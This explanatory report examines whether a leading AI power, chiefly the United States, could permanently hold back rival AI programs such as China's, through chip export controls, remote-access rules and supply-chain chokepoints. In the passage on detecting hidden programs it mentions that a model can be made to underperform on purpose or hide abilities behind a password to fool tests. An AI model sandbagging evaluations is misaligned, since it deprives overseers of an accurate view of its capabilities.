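# Whether a leading AI power could permanently suppress rival states' AI programs

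## What would permanent suppression of a rival's AI program require?

Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, say openly that they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Developers in other countries want the same, and the strongest of these are in China. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of AI, some authors think that a state that alone had such systems could dominate all others indefinitely. Whether or not they are right, the idea gives the leading state a reason to hold its rivals back. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A leading state might go further and try to stop its rivals from ever catching up, by denying their programs resources, sabotaging them, or threatening to bomb them.

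The *leader* here is the state with the most capable AI, and a *rival* is a state trying to match it. *Suppression* is action by the leader that keeps a rival's AI below a chosen level against the rival's will. A treaty that both sides want is therefore not suppression, and neither is building better AI faster than the rival does. In 2026 the leader is the United States and the main rival is China, so most of the evidence concerns these two countries.

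### What a program needs, and what an outsider can reach

Developers create an AI model through a *training run*, a computation that lasts weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The run produces the *model weights*, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Besides chips, a developer at the frontier needs electricity, data, skilled researchers and good algorithms.

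Chips are the easiest part of a rival's AI program for an outsider to restrict, because the most advanced ones depend on a handful of firms. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists Nvidia, AMD, Micron, TSMC, Samsung and ASML, and places the industry in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries' governments agree, they can block sales through export controls, which require a government license to sell listed goods or services to listed countries or firms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI.

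A company can also get compute without importing chips, by renting it from a data center abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a seller to get a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover a data center that already has its chips, if it starts serving such a customer.

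The other inputs are much harder to restrict than chips. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, cheap and abundant energy, and plenty of data. Export controls can't cut off electricity that a rival generates itself, so the leader would have to damage the rival's grid. It could persuade some researchers to emigrate, but not all of them. Algorithms spread through publications, through the people who know them, and through theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) judged that American developers secured their algorithmic secrets poorly, and perhaps their model weights as well. The leader would therefore also have to secure its own labs, because a rival that stole the weights would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

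Anthropic argues that a leader could nearly succeed by controlling chips alone. It says that talent, data and clever algorithms count for little without enough compute, and that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. A state with more chips therefore finds more improvements, and its lead in hardware becomes a lead in software. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the labs it wants cut off, but the mechanism is plausible. The argument supports only the claim that a rival short of chips will be slower. How much compute is enough also depends on the capability, and the amount a given capability takes changes from year to year.

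### Delay, a fixed gap, and exclusion

A leader could aim for three results. It could delay a rival, so that China, for example, builds some system in 2030 instead of 2028. It could hold the rival at a fixed distance, so that the rival gets everything the leader gets, but always, say, eighteen months later. Or it could exclude the rival, so that the rival never passes a chosen level of capability.

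A fixed lead doesn't stop a rival from reaching the same capabilities later. In the more favorable of the two futures that Anthropic sketches, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China then matches the American releases of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If one of those releases can find exploitable flaws in other countries' software, China gets that capability a year or two later. The delay can be valuable because it lets the defender patch first. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, finds such flaws, and the company reports that with its help Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

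Evidence that export controls delay a rival is also weak evidence that they could exclude it permanently. A Chinese lab might finish a model a year late because the controls left it short of chips. To conclude from that delay that controls could exclude China, we would need to know what happens in all the years that follow, and there are two reasons to expect those years to differ from the first.

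As researchers improve their algorithms, reaching a given capability takes less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability requires sixteen times the compute a rival has, and better methods halve that requirement every year. The rival would reach it in four years without adding any chips. The leader uses the better methods too and may be further ahead than ever by then, but it will have failed if its aim was to keep the rival below that level.

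The other reason is that the rival reacts. Losing a supplier gives it a strong motive to build a replacement industry, which takes years to show up in the figures. Barnett and Scher list this among the possible side effects of export controls, along with the chance that scarcity makes engineers more inventive. Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls and that little evidence suggests Chinese production will challenge the American and allied lead. That's a fair reply about the next few years, but the production forecast it cites runs only to 2027, and a claim about permanent exclusion needs to hold long after that.

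### Four conditions

To exclude a rival for good, a leader would have to do four things together.

To suppress a rival's AI program permanently, the leading power would have to cut off inputs faster than the rival could replace them. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have found at least three ways to make up for the chips they can't buy. The first is smuggling. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is renting computing power abroad, and Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly training their flagship models in Southeast Asia. The third is distillation, which means collecting a stronger American model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts and training their own model to imitate it. Washington's rule on rented computing power came at least six months after the press reported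 the practice. A leader that only wants to slow a rival down can tolerate such delays, but permanent suppression would require closing each workaround before the rival could use it to reach the capability the leader wants to deny it.

The leading power must also find the AI work its rival hides. Barnett and Scher list ways a government might do this, including tracking chips and data centers, watching a power grid for signs of a training run, and noticing when well-known experts stop publishing. Testing the rival's models is of limited help, because a developer can make a model underperform on purpose or lock its full abilities behind a password. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high for now, since frontier training takes so many chips, but warn that this could change. A leader that only wants to delay its rival can miss a site and still do plenty of damage at the others, but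 one missed site may be enough to make permanent suppression fail.

The suppressing state must also withstand the rival's response. A state that expects permanent subordination has little reason for restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that adversaries would start a preventive conflict, meaning a war to stop a future capability, and would accept some risk of nuclear escalation if they thought their sovereignty was at stake. The more completely suppression works, the stronger this motive becomes. Both sides have tolerated export controls, probably in part because the controls leave China able to compete.

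Finally, the leader must sustain all of this every year against every state capable of mounting a program. If it has a 95 percent chance of success in any one year against one rival, its chance of succeeding for twenty years in a row is about 36 percent. Against three such rivals, the chance is under 5 percent. This calculation treats years and rivals as independent, which is too simple. A state that fails for a decade may give up, while one that finds a way around the controls will keep using it. Still, the calculation shows how demanding permanent suppression is. The leader's own policy must also stay consistent. American presidents of both parties have wanted to restrict China's access to chips, but they have not agreed for long on how. The rule of November 2026 also rescinded the previous administration's main framework for controlling the worldwide spread of AI chips, which officials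 had already said they would not enforce, according to National Law Review.

The conditions affect one another. For example, a rival with few chips has less to hide, and a leader that has frightened its allies will find it harder to control chips. A leader that completely fails to meet one condition can still delay a rival, sometimes by a lot.

### Who wants a lead, and who wants suppression

The goal of most published proposals is a lead over rivals. Anthropic's paper, which describes a fixed or growing gap, is the clearest example. Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, and thinks these measures could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, and thinks a large American lead would make talks with China about AI safety more productive.

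Amodei's own essays go further than his company's paper. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, until its adversaries decided they were better off not competing. The lead may be temporary, but the strategy aims for a lasting result, in which the weaker side accepts exclusion as part of a bargain made under pressure. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that it is against American security interests regardless of one's ethical views.

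In the 2026 essay, Amodei says that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years. On this view, export controls only have to work until the democracies have something stronger that they could use to "contain" the autocracies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024. He wanted an American-led alliance to gain a decisive lead and then offer China a nonproliferation deal from a position of strength. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a scenario they call the US National Project on his account and Amodei's. In it, the United States races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide, which would fully suppress rival programs. Barnett and Scher favor an internationally agreed halt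 and describe the project to warn against it. They list seven ways it could fail, including war, loss of control over the AI, and the discovery that the steps needed to secure the world are too invasive for any government to take.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also described such a plan and rejected it. In their "monopoly strategy" (2025), one state races to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, and argue that the threat of it will deter states from trying. They named this claim Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that a successful monopolist could forcibly stop all other AI programs and make its own dominance permanent.

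### A leader months ahead, and a leader alone with superintelligence

These proposals mix two situations that need separate answers. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of China's best. A leader in that position has customs officers, spies, hackers and aircraft, and we can study how well these have worked against other countries' technology programs. A leader that alone possessed superintelligence might have means nobody has seen, and the evidence about those is almost entirely argument. Such a leader might be able to suppress its rivals even if one only months ahead can't, but that wouldn't help a leader that never gets far enough ahead.

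Whether a leader can move from one situation to the other depends on how leads grow. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help to design the next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions this, arguing that each step of self-improvement might yield less than the one before, in which case the followers would stay close. It adds that very advanced AI might well overpower a state that has only today's systems, yet fail to overpower one whose systems are slightly behind. So it matters how far behind the rival is when superintelligence arrives. A rival that sees the gap about to widen permanently has a strong reason to act before it does.

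The leader does not have to be a democracy, either. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous candidate, but he ranks democracies next because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could bypass the usual safeguards. The four conditions are the same for Beijing as for Washington, but the means of pressure differ. The United States and its allies control today's chokepoints in chip-making, so a leading China would have to use something else, perhaps the raw minerals that chip factories consume. Barnett and Scher leave open how much that could slow other countries.

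## How far can export controls hold a rival back?

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data center, and at some stages only one company in the world can do the work. Export controls depend on these sole suppliers. A government with influence over one of them can deny a rival something essential without knowing anything about the rival's laboratories.

### Where the supply chain narrows

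Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, designs its processors but doesn't make them. It has relied on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make its best data center processors. Samsung and Intel also run advanced chip factories, called fabs, but they make far fewer AI processors.

TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors on a chip, and each transistor uses less electricity. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that produce it. ASML's American subsidiary developed the light source, which gives the US government a say in where the machines go. China has never received an EUV machine, but it has bought many of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A fab can make fairly advanced chips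 with these by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

A fast processor also needs fast memory, or it spends most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a piece of silicon that connects them. This last step, called packaging, has sometimes limited the supply of AI chips more than making the processors has.

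After packaging, the supply chain widens again. Companies in many countries build the chips into servers, and thousands of resellers and data center operators buy them. A server is small enough to smuggle in a van, whereas smuggling an EUV machine is impractical because it is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

How long an export control holds a rival back also depends on where in the supply chain it applies. Seizing a shipment of chips deprives the rival of only those chips, while stopping ASML from delivering a machine deprives it of all the chips that machine would have helped make over many years. This is why Anthropic wants Washington to restrict spare parts and servicing for the DUV machines China already has, as well as sales of new ones.

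### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules, restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment to China. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls the rule a sea change, partly because it limited what Americans anywhere in the world could do for Chinese chipmakers, even where no American product was involved. The bureau can also regulate goods that foreign companies make abroad if they use American technology or tools. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the bureau can regulate the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

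To decide which chips to restrict, the bureau uses a measure called *total processing performance*, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, but only if they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections between chips without changing the processors, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

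In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and added one for *performance density*, roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The bureau also required licenses for more countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, because it had seen Chinese entities getting restricted goods through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

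The bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the package was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule left 18 allies generally unrestricted, shut out countries under an American arms embargo, and set intermediate limits for all other countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025). It also restricted the export of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

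The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce this system, but it had no replacement ready. Companies were no longer sure which older rules still applied. In June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained new guidance confirming that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a license.

Meanwhile the administration changed its mind about which chips to allow into China itself. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer on condition that Nvidia give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 it also eased limits on the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. An exporter can ship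 to China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to American customers. It must also show that American orders won't suffer, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | When Nvidia could sell it in China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 2023, until autumn |
| H20 | 2,368 | Early 2024 to April 2025, then with a license from summer 2025 |
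| H200 | 15,824 | With a license from January 2026 |

The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, which is hard to reconcile with any steady plan to keep China below a given level of compute. Permission to sell didn't restore Nvidia's business in China. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Singh reported in November 2026 (*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*) that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market.

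### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent access to AI chips that export controls kept them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The 2023 rule required a license to export chips "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether that included chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security had even advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

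On November 16, 2026, as President Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, the administration released a rule to close this gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Reports differ on the dates, but the rule took effect on November 19, the day the Federal Register published it.

To curb smuggling, the rule now requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the receiving company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which such exports need a license, up from about 40. The government can add others, and threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

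Another part covers renting. The license requirement applies when a data center's customers from China or other embargoed countries rent more than 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar press estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s.

A data center at the threshold, with 750 H100s, could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek put that training at about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the same 750 chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the line that the AI Diffusion Rule drew for model weights. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any rented cluster that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

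Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the bureau adds up the capacity of separate sites if a network lets them operate as a single pool. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly over such a network, so a company couldn't get around the rule by renting 700 chips in each of twenty places for training. Each site can run a finished model for its own users without the others, so a Chinese company could probably still spread that work over many small data centers. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use.

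Enforcement depends heavily on what exporters can learn about their customers' customers. An exporter must find out who uses a data center and who owns those users. If the data center won't provide this information, the government presumes the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Data centers that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

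The rule doesn't ban renting, though. The bureau will review applications case by case, and has not explained how it will decide. It may also have to defend the rule in court. The bureau had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The House passed such a bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not when Anthropic wrote in May. The bureau now says some of this renting had been illegal since 2023, and advises companies that broke the old rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls claims of this kind "significant but contestable".

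The export controls also tighten the rules for fabs, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may try to design its own and have an advanced foreign fab make them, perhaps through an intermediary. Fabs and packaging companies now need a license to hand over the most powerful processors unless the designer has US government approval or belongs to an authorized group.

### How much gets through

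Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because only detected cases can be counted. The Supermicro case, which involves an alleged $2.5 billion in diverted servers, suggests that the higher figures are plausible. If each server held eight chips and cost $300,000, a reasonable price for an H100 server, that alleged scheme alone involved about 67,000 chips.

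American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department nonetheless decided not to put it on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, and Singh reports that critics blamed the commerce secretary. Megaspeed may have broken no law. A data center company has an ordinary reason to buy thousands of chips, so officials can't identify diversion from the purchase alone. They have to find out where the chips are afterward and be willing to act on what they find.

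Chinese companies seem to be getting the most advanced chips as well. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that he had found four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, developing their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, and Washington doesn't allow its export to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it deserves some caution, but Anthropic cites American government and media reports that say much the same about DeepSeek.

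Renting is probably easier to measure, since many of the data centers operate openly. According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. This is a second-hand forecast, but it allows a rough calculation of what the November rule could achieve. If China's total compute doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set China back by about five months, and losing a third by about seven. Those delays would be useful to a leader that is only months ahead. They are upper limits, because some customers would get licenses or turn to smuggled or Chinese chips.

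### A large gap in compute, a small gap in models

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures compare the two companies' annual output, so they leave out the chips that China already has, imports or rents. Anthropic also cites a study which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. China would then have about 8 percent of the two countries' combined compute, and a slightly smaller share of the world's. Its current share is presumably higher, because the controls still have loopholes.

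The best Chinese models are much closer than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic's less precise figure from May, at least several months, is consistent with that.

Part of the difference comes from comparing a ratio with a length of time. If frontier developers use four times as much compute each year, a developer with one eleventh of the leader's compute is only about 21 months behind. But that is still three times the Chinese labs' seven-month lag, so something else must be helping them.

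Individual developers train AI models, and American compute is divided among several competing ones, which use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese lab with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into one training run. It also learns from whatever the leaders publish and from distilling their models. A developer that comes second already knows that the result is achievable, so it runs fewer failed experiments.

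Tests of a model measure what one copy can do, but not how many copies a country can run, which depends directly on compute. A Chinese lab might match an American model and still be able to run only a tenth as many copies of its own. This hardly matters if people do most of the research, but it could matter enormously once AI systems do it. The gap in models might then grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The current seven-month lag may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in 2030. The lag could be longer by then, or it could be shorter if the rival builds its own chip industry and narrows the gap in compute.

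### Have the controls worked?

Anthropic says that the controls have been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent and workarounds. Its best evidence is that executives at leading Chinese labs name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. One executive at a Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to complain. But they also have to explain to investors and officials why they are behind, and they keep giving the same explanation.

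The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, takes the opposite view. It argues that Chinese firms are hard to slow, let alone stop, and cites the strong models DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 and Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire Chinese chip supply chain. It also says that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt now basically admits that the controls failed.

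DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence for this than it looks. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally because of the flaw in the 2022 rule, so V3 mostly shows that a badly drawn control doesn't work. The point about Huawei is stronger. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had little reason to switch from Nvidia's chips. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and switching would mean rewriting and retesting a great deal of code. A future American ban would do less damage as more of these companies switch.

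Anthropic and the Cairo Review could both be right, since the controls can leave Chinese labs short of chips now and also create the customers a Chinese chip industry needs to grow. The practical dispute is whether selling China more chips would slow that industry down. Nvidia has long argued that it would, by keeping Chinese developers on American technology. But the Chinese executive Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's attitude to the H20 also suggests they wouldn't. If so, selling chips gives China more compute with very little benefit to the United States, while refusing to sell them gains some time but doesn't solve the long-run problem.

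Nothing so far suggests that export controls could shut China out of AI development. They seem to have slowed its labs, but nobody can measure by how much with any precision, because we can't observe how the labs would have progressed without the controls.

### What the controls cost the leader

The Cairo Review essay puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, across companies from Nvidia to SK Hynix. That seems high for the makers of AI chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban of April 2025, but customers elsewhere have been buying nearly every advanced chip that TSMC could make for it. Makers of chip-making equipment are more exposed. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and no other country is waiting to buy the same machines. These companies fund research from their revenue, so lost sales could eventually weaken the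 lead that the controls protect.

Much of the burden falls on allies. The essay describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants in the original controls, and says both still resist some of Washington's demands. The AI Diffusion Rule drew protests from partner governments and industry before the Trump administration dropped it. The November rule is narrower, but chip designers based in Israel, a close American partner, can't qualify for the authorized group and need individual approval. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that don't already have it. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gets a presumption that Washington will approve its licenses.

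Some governments are cooperating with US export controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington will need many more such decisions from governments that profit from renting chips to Chinese customers.

A rival can also retaliate against export controls. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many other parts. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into radio and power chips. The day after the December 2024 controls on memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production.

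On September 30, 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the companies they own, which would have affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths, including some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese materials. Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and each side suspended its measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) stayed the subsidiaries rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026. China had used its control of rare earths, which the United States couldn't quickly replace, to get an American control suspended. The chip controls stayed in place, but a leader that wants to keep tightening them has to expect this response each time.

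### If China led

If China had the best AI and the United States were trying to catch up, withholding rare earths and gallium, the obvious materials to deny, would be a poor way to stop the American AI program. A fab and its suppliers use small amounts of these materials, a government can stockpile several years' supply, and refining is an old technology that the United States once used on a large scale. New mines and refineries would be expensive and dirty and would take years to build, but engineers know how to build them, whereas nobody outside ASML has made a commercial EUV machine.

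If China cut off mineral exports, makers of cars, weapons and electronics would be hurt before AI developers. This makes minerals useful for bargaining, as 2025 showed, because a government will make concessions to reopen its car factories. If China made the cutoff permanent to hold back American AI, it would lose that bargaining power and give every buyer a reason to pay for another source.

China could do more harm with electrical equipment. It makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and a large share of the other hardware that connects data centers to power, and American developers are already struggling to get electricity fast enough. Withholding this equipment would slow new data center construction but wouldn't affect data centers already running. American companies could turn to gas turbines and to suppliers in South Korea, Japan and Europe, but they would have to pay more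 and wait for delivery.

A leading China could also refuse to sell its own AI chips, but this would hurt only countries that had come to depend on them. The United States and its allies would still have Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. To deny them as much compute as they now deny China, Beijing would have to stop TSMC's fabs in Taiwan from supplying them, which it couldn't do through export licensing. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

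## Could a rival catch up without imported chips?

A rival that can't import chips can make its own, use the ones it has more efficiently, or copy the leader's models. China is doing all three, and it doesn't need to build the world's best AI to defeat suppression.

### Huawei's chips

China's main substitute for Nvidia's processors is the Ascend series, designed by Huawei and made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei aims to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion the year before.

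A 950PR has about half the total processing performance of an H100, as the American export rules measure it, so 750,000 of them would equal roughly 380,000 H100s. That is a very small fraction of Nvidia's output.

That is a lot of computing power for a single training run. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 380,000 H100s would take about eight days to carry out 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Huawei's chips would do worse in practice, because their software is less mature and many customers share them. But a tenth of them, working half as efficiently, would still need only about five months. If Huawei comes close to its target, export controls alone can't keep China from training a model with 10²⁶ operations, though they can still keep its total computing power far below America's.

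Huawei can't make enough AI chips to fill its orders. Its previous model, the Ascend 910C, had sold out by August 2026, and Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reports that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September the company admitted that supply was not keeping up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Beijing has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers in which 80 percent of the chips would be domestic, but James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that Chinese factories can supply enough chips by 2028.

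Huawei concedes that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's best. It makes up for this by wiring many of them together into what it calls super-nodes. This takes more electricity, which China has in abundance. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 super-nodes of 910C chips are in use. It also reports that a successor to the 950, twice as fast, is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

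### What limits production

SMIC makes the 950PR with a "7-nanometer class" process called N+3. The number labels a generation of chip-making, and lower numbers mean smaller, more efficient transistors. TSMC began selling 7-nanometer chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometers. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a July 2026 teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 found that SMIC was packing transistors more densely than before but remained far behind in energy efficiency.

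SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised its yield of usable Ascend chips from 20 to 40 percent within a year. No reliable figure for 2026 is public, though Tom's Hardware describes yields as still well below TSMC's. Defects affect a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are much larger. If defects fall at random and 70 percent of small phone chips have none, only 17 percent (0.7⁵) of chips five times that size will have none. Designers can make some of the defective chips usable by switching off the faulty parts.

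Huawei is not currently held back by a shortage of lithography machines. An American think tank counted about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in China at the start of 2026, according to the Russian report *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). Immersion machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer patterns, are the best that China can buy. Around 270 of them are a model that the think tank thinks could each support more than 100,000 910C-class chips a year, given the right supporting equipment. That would total about 27 million chips a year, but the same machines also have to make chips for phones, cars and other products. The real limit is therefore far lower, though still well above what Huawei produces. Chinese companies bought about 180 of these machines in 2024 and 2025, while Washington was tightening its controls on chips.

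SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers want to use this capacity. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) describes a plan to raise output from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 (a monthly figure, according to Tom's Hardware) within one or two years. A more ambitious target would add another 500,000 by 2030.

Memory is a tighter constraint. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is about to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts its yield at 20 to 30 percent, against around 70 percent at SK Hynix in South Korea. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. A company would not normally start selling at such low yields, but Chinese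 chipmakers are so short of memory that they pay several times the usual price through unofficial channels.

### Replacing ASML

A ban on servicing China's existing chipmaking machines would hurt, so Beijing is also trying to build its own. In July 2026 Reuters identified a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

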